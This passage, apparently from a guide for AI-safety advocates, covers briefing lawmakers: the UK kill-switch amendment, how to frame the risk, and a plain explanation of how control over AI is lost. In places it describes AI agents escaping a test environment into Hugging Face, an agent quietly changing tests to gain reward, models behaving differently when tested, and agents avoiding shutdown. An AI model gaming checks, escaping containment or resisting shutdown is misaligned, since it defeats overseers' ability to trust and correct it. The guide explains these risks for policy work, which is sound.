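Since the parliamentarian complained about going home "very aware", García Martínez has brought up the next step earlier in the conversation, so that the problem doesn't seem hopeless. Briefers can only do this if they have already agreed on what the step is.

When Akash recommended a licensing system for the most advanced AI in 2023, many staffers asked to see it written up as a short bill. Akash didn't have one, and later concluded that people take advocates more seriously when they bring draft legislation. A draft also shows the office what it would be agreeing to, because it has to specify which companies are covered and who enforces the rules. It's easy to agree to "regulate frontier AI" without settling those details.

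Few offices will want a whole bill. Akash estimated that about one in ten was thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. The others need a smaller request. The ratings here are rough, and the political risk varies with the lawmaker's party and seat.

| Request | Work for the office | Political risk |
|---|---|---|
| Put a written question to a minister (UK) or write to a federal agency (US) | An hour or so, less with a draft | Low, since asking commits the lawmaker to very little |
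| Introduce the advocate to a colleague | One email | Low in public, though the lawmaker is vouching for the visitor |
| Question a witness in committee | A few hours, and a seat on the committee | Low |
| Speak in a debate | Half a day | Moderate, because opponents can quote the speech |
| Sign a public statement | Minutes | Moderate, and higher if the wording is stark |
| Add a name to a colleague's bill or amendment | A few hours to check the text | Moderate, and higher if party leaders dislike it |
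| Introduce a bill or amendment | Days or weeks | High, because the lawmaker has to defend every line |
| Vote against the party | Minutes | Highest |

The effort a request takes is often a poor guide to its risk for the lawmaker. Signing a statement takes less time than drafting a good question, but the lawmaker may have to explain the signature for years. A written question suits someone who is curious but unconvinced, because the answer will be useful to them whether or not they end up agreeing with the advocate. For example, an MP could ask the technology secretary what powers the government has to make a UK data centre shut down a dangerous AI system, and how quickly it could use them.

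### What happened to the kill switch amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbench MP with a degree in information systems, asked for exactly that power in 2026. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with him on a new clause, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models.

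UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and operators could have applied to the High Court for relief.

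ControlAI overstates the amendment by saying that it "defines superintelligence", possibly for the first time in law. The word appears only at the end, in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament. One of these subjects is AI that can escape human oversight and threaten national security, "including systems described as" superintelligent. A staffer who relied on ControlAI's summary would have given the MP a claim that anyone with the text could refute.

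Eleven MPs added their names: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Sobel promoted the clause in the press and in a debate on national emergencies on 2 June, where he told MPs that the UK could not "pull the plug" in an AI emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Speaking in someone else's debate is one of the easier ways to draw attention to an amendment.

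The Commons reached NC12 on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel's argument that one big AI-driven attack could cost more than preparing every data centre for a shutdown. Sobel said the preparations would be cheap but gave no figure. He ruled out pushing the clause to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the Bill. Two other Labour MPs then spoke in support. One, Melanie Ward, also spoke about constituents who objected to a huge data centre planned beside their village.

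The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their systems put national security at risk. Such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked to meet Narayan together with Ward, and the minister agreed immediately.

MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected all of them, by 255 votes to 77, 258 to 151 and 246 to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They then passed the Bill without NC12. With the government against it, the clause would almost certainly have lost too, and its Labour supporters would have had to defy their own party. By not pressing it to a vote, Sobel got a meeting and a minister's statement of what the existing powers cover. But Narayan did not promise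 the emergency exercises or the shutdown equipment, without which an order might take hours to carry out.

The kill switch idea survived in the House of Lords, where Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed it as an amendment with ControlAI's backing, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that in late August peers were still proposing amendments to the Bill for its Grand Committee, where the Lords holds no votes. By then the proposal had attracted allies with aims of their own. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed it in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem*, but called it half a solution and raised the need for technological sovereignty. He may be right, but British cloud companies like his would gain customers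 if the government agreed.

### Deciding what to concede

García Martínez compares a policy to a building and advises campaigners not to "lose the permit" over a detail as small as a windowsill. Someone who wants a carbon price may prefer a tax to emissions trading, but if either would work, insisting on the tax loses allies needlessly. Campaigners should decide before the meeting which parts of a proposal are essential, and tell the lawmaker which parts they would trade.

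The essential part of NC12 was the ability to shut a system down quickly. The six-monthly reports could have become annual without much loss, and the wording about superintelligence could have been cut. The exercises were worth keeping, even though they look like an administrative detail, because a shutdown order that nobody has practised may not work. An advocate who hadn't thought about this in advance might have offered to drop them first, because they were the part that cost companies money.

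The whole amendment was a modest request for ControlAI, which wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. A British minister can't switch off a data centre in Texas, so a lawmaker might reasonably ask why a group that fears extinction is spending its time on the amendment. The briefer could answer that the power would help in some emergencies, and that the debate got ministers talking about AI that escapes human control. It would be much harder to defend a claim that the amendment would prevent extinction.

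Advocates should refuse some compromises. If a lawmaker's office proposes replacing a shutdown power with a voluntary code, for example, the advocate should say plainly that the code is not an adequate substitute, but can still ask the lawmaker to put a question to the minister. Praising the code to keep the relationship friendly would give the lawmaker a reason to believe the problem is solved.

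### Lobbying and charity rules

The request can also decide which laws apply to the meeting. The UK's register of consultant lobbyists covers people paid by clients to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants, so it leaves out a campaign group's own staff and any conversation with a backbencher. Scotland's broader register includes paid staff who speak face to face with members of its parliament, but exempts many small organisations. A charity in England and Wales may campaign to change the law in support of its charitable purpose, but may not back a party or candidate. In the US, a group that lobbies Congress through its own employees generally has to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying (the threshold since 2025) and has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and devotes at least a fifth of their working time to lobbying. Unpaid volunteers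 don't have to register. A 501(c)(3) charity may do a limited amount of lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby without limit. Explaining how AI works doesn't usually count towards the charity's limit, but asking a member to vote for a particular bill does. Groups that take money or direction from abroad should also get advice on the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

### Thirty minutes with a lawmaker

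Akash usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions or would rather hear about Akash's work. Most preferred to listen first. Akash kept the introduction short, and staffers often then asked about other topics, such as deepfakes or how to regulate without losing to China. A briefer who fills all 30 minutes with slides won't find out what the staffer wanted to ask.

This plan keeps half the meeting for questions. It draws on practitioners' advice, and nobody has tested it against another:

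| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The visitors say who they are, who pays them and, in one sentence, what they will ask for |
| 2–4 | They ask what the lawmaker has seen of AI and what constituents say about it |
| 4–10 | One of them explains the problem, with a single example, while the other takes notes |
| 10–12 | They set out the request, hand over the draft and mention the main objection to it |
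| 12–27 | The lawmaker and staffer ask questions |
| 27–30 | Everyone agrees who will do what and by when, and the visitors ask whom else they should meet |

Lawmakers are often late, and votes interrupt meetings. When the division bell rings in Westminster, an MP has eight minutes to reach the voting lobby. Visitors who were saving their request for the end lose the chance to put it to the MP. If they mentioned it at the start, they can hand the draft to the staffer and carry on without the MP.

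If the lawmaker spends all 15 minutes on fake images of schoolgirls, the briefers should answer as well as they can and accept that they may need a second meeting to cover loss of control. If the lawmaker has no questions, the briefers can ask what would make the request difficult for the office. The answer may be a problem they can fix, such as a clash with a colleague's bill.

Akash brought nothing printed at first and regretted it. A response to the consultation was more than 20 pages long, far too much for a busy staffer, and halfway through the two months Akash started bringing a one-page summary. Business cards were surprisingly popular. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres offers a four-page handout covering expert warnings, the growth of AI's abilities, incidents and a policy proposal, along with a one-page card for the briefer. Four pages may suit a legislative assistant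 who has to write a memo, but the request should still be on the first page, because many people won't turn the page.

### Following up

The first message should go out within a day, while the staffer still remembers who the visitors were. It should fit on one screen and contain:

- the request in one sentence, with the draft attached in a form the office can edit
- what each side agreed to do, with dates
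- answers to any questions the visitors couldn't answer in the room, with the sources
- a correction of anything they got wrong
- the one-page summary
- the name of an independent expert the office could call, ideally one who disagrees with the visitors about something important.

A staffer who has heard only one side will have to find the other before advising the lawmaker. They may be grateful if an advocate sends the name of an expert who disagrees, though few advocates will enjoy doing so.

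Akash wrote to everyone once the consultation response was finished, and sent personal messages after the best meetings. A minority of staffers then sent questions or drafts, introduced colleagues, or wanted to work on proposals together. Akash thought most of the trip's value came from these staffers. By Akash's count, only about four (three Democrats and a Republican) both cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. Akash also admitted that a pleasant meeting is hard to interpret, because being polite is part of a staffer's job. An office shows interest much more clearly when it sends its own draft for comment.

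After the first message, an advocate should write when there is something the office can use. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* describes a volunteer who had already met with one legislator's office when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The volunteer sent the office reliable coverage and analysis of the break-in. This led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant responsible for AI, who has continued to welcome the updates.

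## Choosing how to frame the risk

The volunteer who told an office about the Hugging Face break-in also had to decide how to describe it. The same event can illustrate a loss of control, a threat to national security or the need for safety rules. A *frame* is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) explains that a frame simplifies an issue by stressing some elements and excluding others, which makes certain solutions seem more natural.

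Anyone with 30 minutes to explain AI has to leave most of it out, so omission alone doesn't make a briefing dishonest. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. A briefer could fairly warn a health committee about criminals attacking hospitals, and a defence committee about hostile states attacking power stations. But the briefer would be lying if they told the health committee that the model had already shut hospitals down, and would distort the danger if they hid that the company had released the model only to firms that repair such flaws. A briefer can test an omission by asking whether the lawmaker would feel misled on learning about it.

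### Six common frames

| Frame | What it makes clear | What the listener may miss | Policy it tends to suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings of extinction | How much could be at stake, and that the visitor isn't alone in worrying | How AI could cause it, and how much experts disagree | Almost anything, from research funding to a ban on superintelligence |
| Loss of control | Why the danger could come from the system itself | Harm by people whose AI does exactly what they want | Shutdown powers, limits on what agents may do unsupervised |
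| National security | Who might attack, and what they might hit | Harm to consumers and workers, and misuse by one's own government | Government testing, stronger cyber security |
| Competition with China | Why one country's rules may not be enough | The interest both countries have in avoiding accidents | Export controls, research funding, often lighter rules at home |
| Safety rules as in aviation or medicine | That governments already regulate dangerous technology | How much harder AI is to test | Testing before release, licences, accident investigation |
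| Harms already occurring | Who is suffering now, and how | Dangers that have no victims yet | Liability, rules on deepfakes and on chatbots for children |

Expert warnings of extinction are easy to quote and easy to overstate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. There was no consensus. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). A lawmaker who has heard only that experts fear extinction wouldn't guess this. But the question covered just five years, so an expert could have chosen disinformation and still feared extinction after 2030.

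The national security frame offers a useful way to break down a risk. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, uses security analysts' distinction between threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a hospital, the threat might be a criminal with an AI hacking agent, the vulnerability an out-of-date computer, and the consequence a week of cancelled operations. This distinction helps lawmakers see where they can act, since they may be able to get the computer replaced even if they can do nothing about the criminal.

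Competition with China is the frame most likely to lead lawmakers to a conclusion the briefer didn't intend. An advocate may bring up China to show why AI matters, only for the lawmaker to conclude that the US can't risk any rules. But international regulation has some public support. In a survey experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred it to national regulation, most clearly for military AI.

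Lawmakers can meet the victims of present harms, such as fake nude images. But a law against those images does very little about loss of control, and a lawmaker will probably notice if a briefer brings up the images only to start talking about superintelligence.

### The safety-rules argument

García Martínez often compares AI with other dangerous industries, and sets out the argument like this:

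1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should have to meet strict safety standards.

One way to frame AI risk is to compare AI with other technologies that must be shown to be safe before the public uses them. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies put a medicine through several phases of testing, and aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez finds that parliamentarians usually grasp the point, though discussion of the examples may take up the time meant for AI.

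The argument has a gap. The second premise describes what governments do, while the conclusion is about what they ought to do. Someone who believes that drug regulators keep good medicines from patients for years could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. "Comparable" also needs explaining, since AI resembles medicine in some ways and not in others. A more careful version would be:

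1. Governments should require evidence of safety before release when a product could seriously harm people who can't judge the danger themselves, provided the tests reveal enough to justify their cost.
2. Frontier models could cause harm of that kind.
3. Tests of frontier models reveal enough to justify their cost.
4. Therefore, governments should require evidence of safety before companies release frontier models.

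This version doesn't depend on extinction, because a model that helps criminals break into hospitals satisfies the second premise. The third premise is the hardest to defend.

Bridges are a poor comparison for AI because engineers can calculate how steel behaves under a load, but nobody can calculate what a model will do. Medicines are closer, since regulators approve drugs that scientists only partly understand if trials show that patients do well on them. But a medicine has a stated use and dose, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things and connect it to new tools after its release. A model might also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Aviation has become safe partly because investigators learned from decades of crashes, but the worst AI accidents might not leave anyone the chance to learn from them.

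Timing also matters, because a rule that applies only when a company releases a model wouldn't cover dangerous tests, such as the one during which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

The comparison therefore makes a good case for independent testing, accident investigations and the power to withdraw a product. It's a much weaker case for letting companies build superintelligence once they have proved it safe, because nobody knows what the proof would look like. For now, requiring one would amount to a ban. A briefer who wants a ban should say so, and not present it as ordinary product safety.

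Voters seem to support formal review of AI about as much without the drug analogy as with it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June, and 68% preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a lighter approach. In a separate question, 65% supported a formal review before release. The two questions had different formats, so the comparison is only rough.

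### What state legislators clicked on

The closest thing to a test of AI frames on legislators is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). It reports a field experiment, which randomly assigns people in their ordinary setting to different treatments. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, using six versions of the email. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control described only the think tank. Each approach came in two frames, one about the ethical and social effects of AI and the other about economic and technological competition.

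One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another was about the growing rivalry between the US and China. All the emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat these results as equal. The percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the stories. Schiff and Schiff also report that the ethical and economic frames did equally well, regardless of party. They had expected legislators to prefer the economic frame, because so much policy discussion treats AI as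 a tool of innovation.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states with little experience of AI policy. The legislatures with the fewest sources of information are therefore the hardest to interest by email, which makes them harder to help.

A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an intern, was curious, not that the legislator learned anything, changed their mind or later voted differently. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT and compared ethics with competition, and none of the emails tested a warning about extinction or loss of control. Members of Congress had hardly used such frames either. Among their 1,477 tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, Schiff counted 417 about innovation, 413 about ethics and 187 about international competition, and notes that an "AI safety" frame became popular only later.

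So the experiment gives a briefer good reason to include a story and no reason to think that ethics will bore legislators, but it can't settle whether to mention extinction.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* tries to answer that demand. The next year a House of Lords committee also considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

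*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on the public in three experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, most were American and 1,500 were British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

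The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

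This is good evidence against the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But lawmakers can worry about both and still have time to act on only one. If a committee holds one AI hearing a year and devotes it to superintelligence, deepfakes won't get a hearing that year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

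*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects most of the argument that warnings about existential risk distract from current harms, but accepts that this could happen when a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and plays down current harms. A briefer can easily avoid playing down current harms. If a lawmaker brings up fake images of schoolgirls, calling them a side issue would be unkind and bad advocacy.

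### Message tests on the public

Messages about extinction have done badly in tests of what makes ordinary people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest. Extinction ranked last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest people.

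This method shows only how messages compare with one another, so even the least popular one might persuade someone who heard no others. The researchers were also looking for ways to mobilise the public, for instance to sign petitions, which is a different task from explaining a risk to one legislator.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports similar results from a British trial. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The article cites these results in arguing that campaigners should stop opening with extinction when they address the public, but it acknowledges that raising extinction with parliamentarians worked for ControlAI.

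People can believe a warning without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that ended in early June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). November's exit poll suggests that AI now matters to far more voters, although its question was different and included data centres.

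The break-in at Hugging Face may have made the danger easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

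Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people stupid, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits García Martínez's experience that concrete examples of worrying behaviour help people understand what AI might do.

All four studies used members of the public. The results still have some value because lawmakers pay attention to what voters care about. But lawmakers also have a duty to consider disasters that most people would rather not think about, and in a meeting they can ask about things a headline leaves out.

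### Whether to name extinction at the start

ControlAI raises extinction risk at the start of its briefings. García Martínez quotes the 2023 statement, hands over the list of signatories and explains who Hinton, Bengio and the company heads are. Parliamentarians skim the list and sometimes remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates. García Martínez then asks what could be worrying these people, and begins to explain how companies develop AI. If a campaigner just says "AI poses an extinction risk", García Martínez argues, the lawmaker will ask how, and the campaigner will have to make the case with no authority to draw on. Some parliamentarians respond to the list by saying that company leaders are exaggerating to attract investment, so it matters that the signatories include academics.

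The staffers and MPs who first saw ControlAI's campaign text all warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have since done so. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should ask how many people gave a piece of feedback, and should require much more evidence to change a core message than a minor one.

The prediction was plainly wrong, but the signatures don't show that the opening was the best available, because nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have backed a text that began with hacking. A parliamentarian could also sign the campaign text without personally expecting AI to kill anyone, because it only reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company leaders have called extinction a global priority. It then says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation.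 García Martínez's rule about feedback also makes campaigners slowest to notice a mistake in the message they care about most.

Akash took the opposite approach in Washington in 2023, mentioning loss of control and superintelligence as part of a longer list of threats without emphasising them. This lets a staffer choose the danger that fits their work, but the staffer may never learn which one prompted the visit. Akash later put more weight on explaining sudden jumps in AI's abilities, especially if AI starts to automate AI research, and thought there was more interest in the subject than before.

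After Coxon's warning in September 2026, the Democratic ranking member who didn't want staffers to spend time studying AI told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their credibility. The same week, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Reactions vary so widely that counting enthusiastic or scornful remarks won't settle the dispute.

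A randomised trial could test which opening works better. Briefers would give the same explanation and make the same request in every meeting, but open with the 2023 statement in half of them and a recent incident in the other half, assigned at random. A few months later, someone who didn't know which opening each lawmaker had heard would check whether the lawmaker could explain the risk accurately, had done what the briefers asked, and would meet them again. Checking the explanation matters because an opening could win signatures from lawmakers who misunderstood the risk.

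Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, ran a field experiment of this general kind, randomly choosing which state legislators received research on pending proposals. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about meeting about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, with briefings on 16 real bills. A trial comparing two ways to open a briefing on AI would need more people. If about a third of lawmakers agreed to the request, a trial with 70 in each group would be likely to detect a difference only if it exceeded 20 percentage points.

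Until someone tests which opening works best, the choice should depend on why the briefer is there. A briefer whose main concern is human extinction should say so within the first few minutes, even if they start with an incident. The lawmaker will find out anyway from the group's website and wonder why the briefer didn't mention it. A briefer who has come about fraud or hacking doesn't need to bring up extinction unless asked.

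### Adjusting the message by party

AI used to divide the US parties less than most subjects. Jacobson and colleagues trace how this changed in state legislatures. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a bill requiring employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review recorded interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it.

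In Colorado, by contrast, the legislature passed a bill about discrimination by AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote in 2021, but a bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes the next year. Insurers had turned out to oppose the insurance bill and civil rights groups to support it. For the facial recognition bill, six academics had given evidence in favour and the industry had sent hardly anyone.

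As in Idaho, frames alone can't explain the votes, because the bills imposed different duties and affected different businesses. Framing also won't remove the partisan difference in the researchers' survey of state legislators, in which 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to something softer.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that keeping the problem vague can help the parties agree to start regulating. They also warn that the result may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side expects stronger rules later and the other hopes to prevent them. A briefer shouldn't copy the tactic, since a lawmaker who has agreed only that AI has "social and ethical risks" hasn't learned much.

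Views on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more safeguards and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the earlier bipartisanship had "ground to a halt". *What Washington Says About AGI* found that few members had publicly taken human-level AI seriously, and that those who had were no more likely to be from one party than the other. That analysis used language models to find and score the statements, so its details are uncertain. The two findings are compatible because members who expect the same of AI can still want different things from government.

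Republicans also disagree among themselves. Toscano and Stone (2026) note in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that the party's leaders twice failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass.

Voters are less divided than their representatives. In the June poll, the AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Republicans were more likely to favor export controls (72% to 61%) and cyber security requirements for developers (71% to 65%), while Democrats were more likely to favor coordinating with allies (55% to 49%). People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which may have inflated the figures for the off switch, but there's no obvious reason why this tendency would hide a large gap between the parties.

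A briefer can honestly choose which example comes first, which part of the proposal gets the most time, and which of the lawmaker's existing commitments to connect it to. The briefer might start with foreign hackers for a Republican on a defence committee, and with an employer that can't explain what its AI agents did for a Democrat on a labour committee. Engagious found that conservatives reluctantly accepted specific measures but disliked "more regulation" as an idea, so telling them exactly what power an agency would have is more persuasive and informative than calling for regulation in general.

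An advocate has to present the same size of risk, the same request and the same main objection to every office. Suppose an advocate tells a Republican office that mandatory testing will help the US race ahead of China, and tells a Democratic office that it will slow the race down. The two offices may well discuss what they heard, because they work on the same committees, look for each other's support on bills, and can both belong to the new House caucus on AI safety. García Martínez advises, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Leaving the same one-page summary with every office is a simple way to follow that advice.

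### One incident in three frames

The Hugging Face break-in began during a cybersecurity test, when OpenAI's agents got out of the environment meant to contain them. A briefer could present the incident in at least three ways.

> "One of the leading AI companies couldn't keep its own agents inside a test."

This is the best opening for a briefing on loss of control because it's accurate and makes the listener want to know how such a thing could happen. The briefer should add that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, or the lawmaker may picture an office chatbot turning on its owner. The incident also doesn't show that agents could defeat a determined effort to shut them down.

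> "If American agents can do this by accident, Chinese agents can do it on purpose, so we have to stay ahead."

The first half is a reasonable warning about misuse. The second half doesn't follow, because the agents that escaped were American and building them faster wouldn't have contained them. A briefer speaking to an office that cares about national security could drop the last clause and ask how well the government's own networks would have held up.

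> "After a plane crash, investigators don't need the airline's permission to look at the wreckage. Who should have that power when AI agents break out of a test?"

This framing is fair and leads directly to a request an office could act on, such as a law on reporting and investigating incidents. But it makes the break-in sound like a familiar kind of accident with a familiar remedy. Investigators could find out how these agents escaped without learning how to contain more capable ones.

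## Explaining AI and loss of control from the beginning

Whichever frame a briefer opens with, the lawmaker will soon want to know how a company could lose control of something it made. García Martínez advises explaining how AI systems work before telling people that some of them scheme. The explanation below sets out the steps that advocates tend to skip in seven short statements, each relying on the one before. Nobody has tested this wording on lawmakers. A briefer can say all of it in under two minutes, then spend the remaining time on whichever step the lawmaker questions.

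### The explanation in seven steps

> Engineers write ordinary software line by line, so when it goes wrong they can usually find the line at fault.

A program is a list of instructions in a language people can read, and the computer carries them out exactly. This description makes ordinary software sound a little better understood than it is. A bank's systems can run to millions of lines that no single employee understands, and some faults go unnoticed for years. The description also leaves out that every AI product contains some ordinary code, such as the code for the chat window. A lawmaker is likely to ask, "Isn't AI just software, then?"

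> Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour like that. A computer program keeps making tiny adjustments to billions of numbers until the model's answers score well.

These numbers, called *parameters*, belong to a *neural network*, which is essentially a very long calculation. The network turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, and produces a probability for each word (or part of a word) that might come next. Stuart Russell, in *Written Testimony*, to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, used the example of a sentence that begins with "Happy", where the next word is very likely to be "birthday". Suppose the network gives "birthday" a probability of only 20%. For each parameter, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given a better prediction, and moves it a little in that direction:

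new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

The slope is how fast the error grows as that parameter rises. After enough repetitions on enough text, the network writes fluently. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two further stages for ChatGPT, in which it learned first from conversations where a paid person played the part of the machine, and then from thousands of people's rankings of its answers. Companies now also reward models for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

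The plain version leaves out the people who choose the text, rank the answers and decide what to reward. A lawmaker may well ask who decides what counts as a good answer, and the briefer can reply that the company does.

> So no engineer typed in the behaviour, and nobody can yet read the numbers well enough to be sure what the model will do.

Each answer depends on a huge number of parameters, and each parameter affects many answers, so developers can rarely fix a problem by changing a single parameter. They can still influence the model a good deal by giving it written instructions or training it further to discourage unwanted behavior.

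People naturally ask how the designers of a system can fail to understand it. When an interviewer on *60 Minutes* asked Geoffrey Hinton this, he replied that researchers had designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". Malo Bourgon quoted the exchange to senators in *Written statement* (2023).

> Companies therefore test the model from the outside, but they can't test everything it might meet.

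Testers give the model questions and tasks and score what it does. Good scores are strong evidence about similar situations and weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. For example, Russell's research group studied programs that play the board game Go and have ratings more than 1,000 points above the best human's. An average player could beat them with a legal but unusual style that wouldn't have troubled a human opponent. This explanation leaves out the monitoring that companies do after release, and the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Lawmakers will probably ask, "Why not test it for longer?"

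> Companies also let models act as agents, which take many steps on their own to finish a job.

The model in an AI agent only produces text. Other software runs some of that text as commands and sends back the results, and the model then produces the next command. Russell pointed out in 2023 that AI systems don't need a body to do harm, because they could already send email, buy services online and hire people. Saying that agents act "on their own" can exaggerate, since the operator chooses which tools the agent has and can insist on approving any payment. If a lawmaker asks, "Couldn't it just ask first?", the answer is that it could, but each request uses up some of the time the company bought the agent to save.

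> An agent can pursue something its makers didn't want without being conscious or evil, because training may have rewarded something slightly different from what they meant.

Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the reward by writing a good program, but also by quietly changing the tests. If cheating succeeds often enough during training, the agent will tend to cheat. Russell calls this general difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally. Russell also suggested that a model trained to imitate people's writing might pick up the writers' aims, such as persuading the reader.

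"Pursue" here means only that the agent keeps choosing steps that lead towards a result, and tries another way when one fails. The sentence leaves open whether an AI system could be conscious, and it leaves out a disagreement among researchers about how stable such goals are. García Martínez finds that some people assume a scheming system must be conscious or evil, and sometimes corrects that assumption before anyone brings it up. Without that correction, the lawmaker will probably ask, "Why would it want anything?"

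> The more capable the agent, the harder it may be to notice the mistake and put it right.

An agent that plans ahead may work out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so avoiding being switched off is a useful step towards almost any goal. This becomes dangerous only if the agent keeps its goal, foresees the interference and has some way to prevent it. This isn't certain to happen, because greater ability can also help. A more capable model may understand better what people meant, and developers can use one AI system to watch another. Experts disagree about whether any of this could end in catastrophe. At this point, most listeners will want to ask why nobody can just turn it off.

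### What researchers can see inside a model

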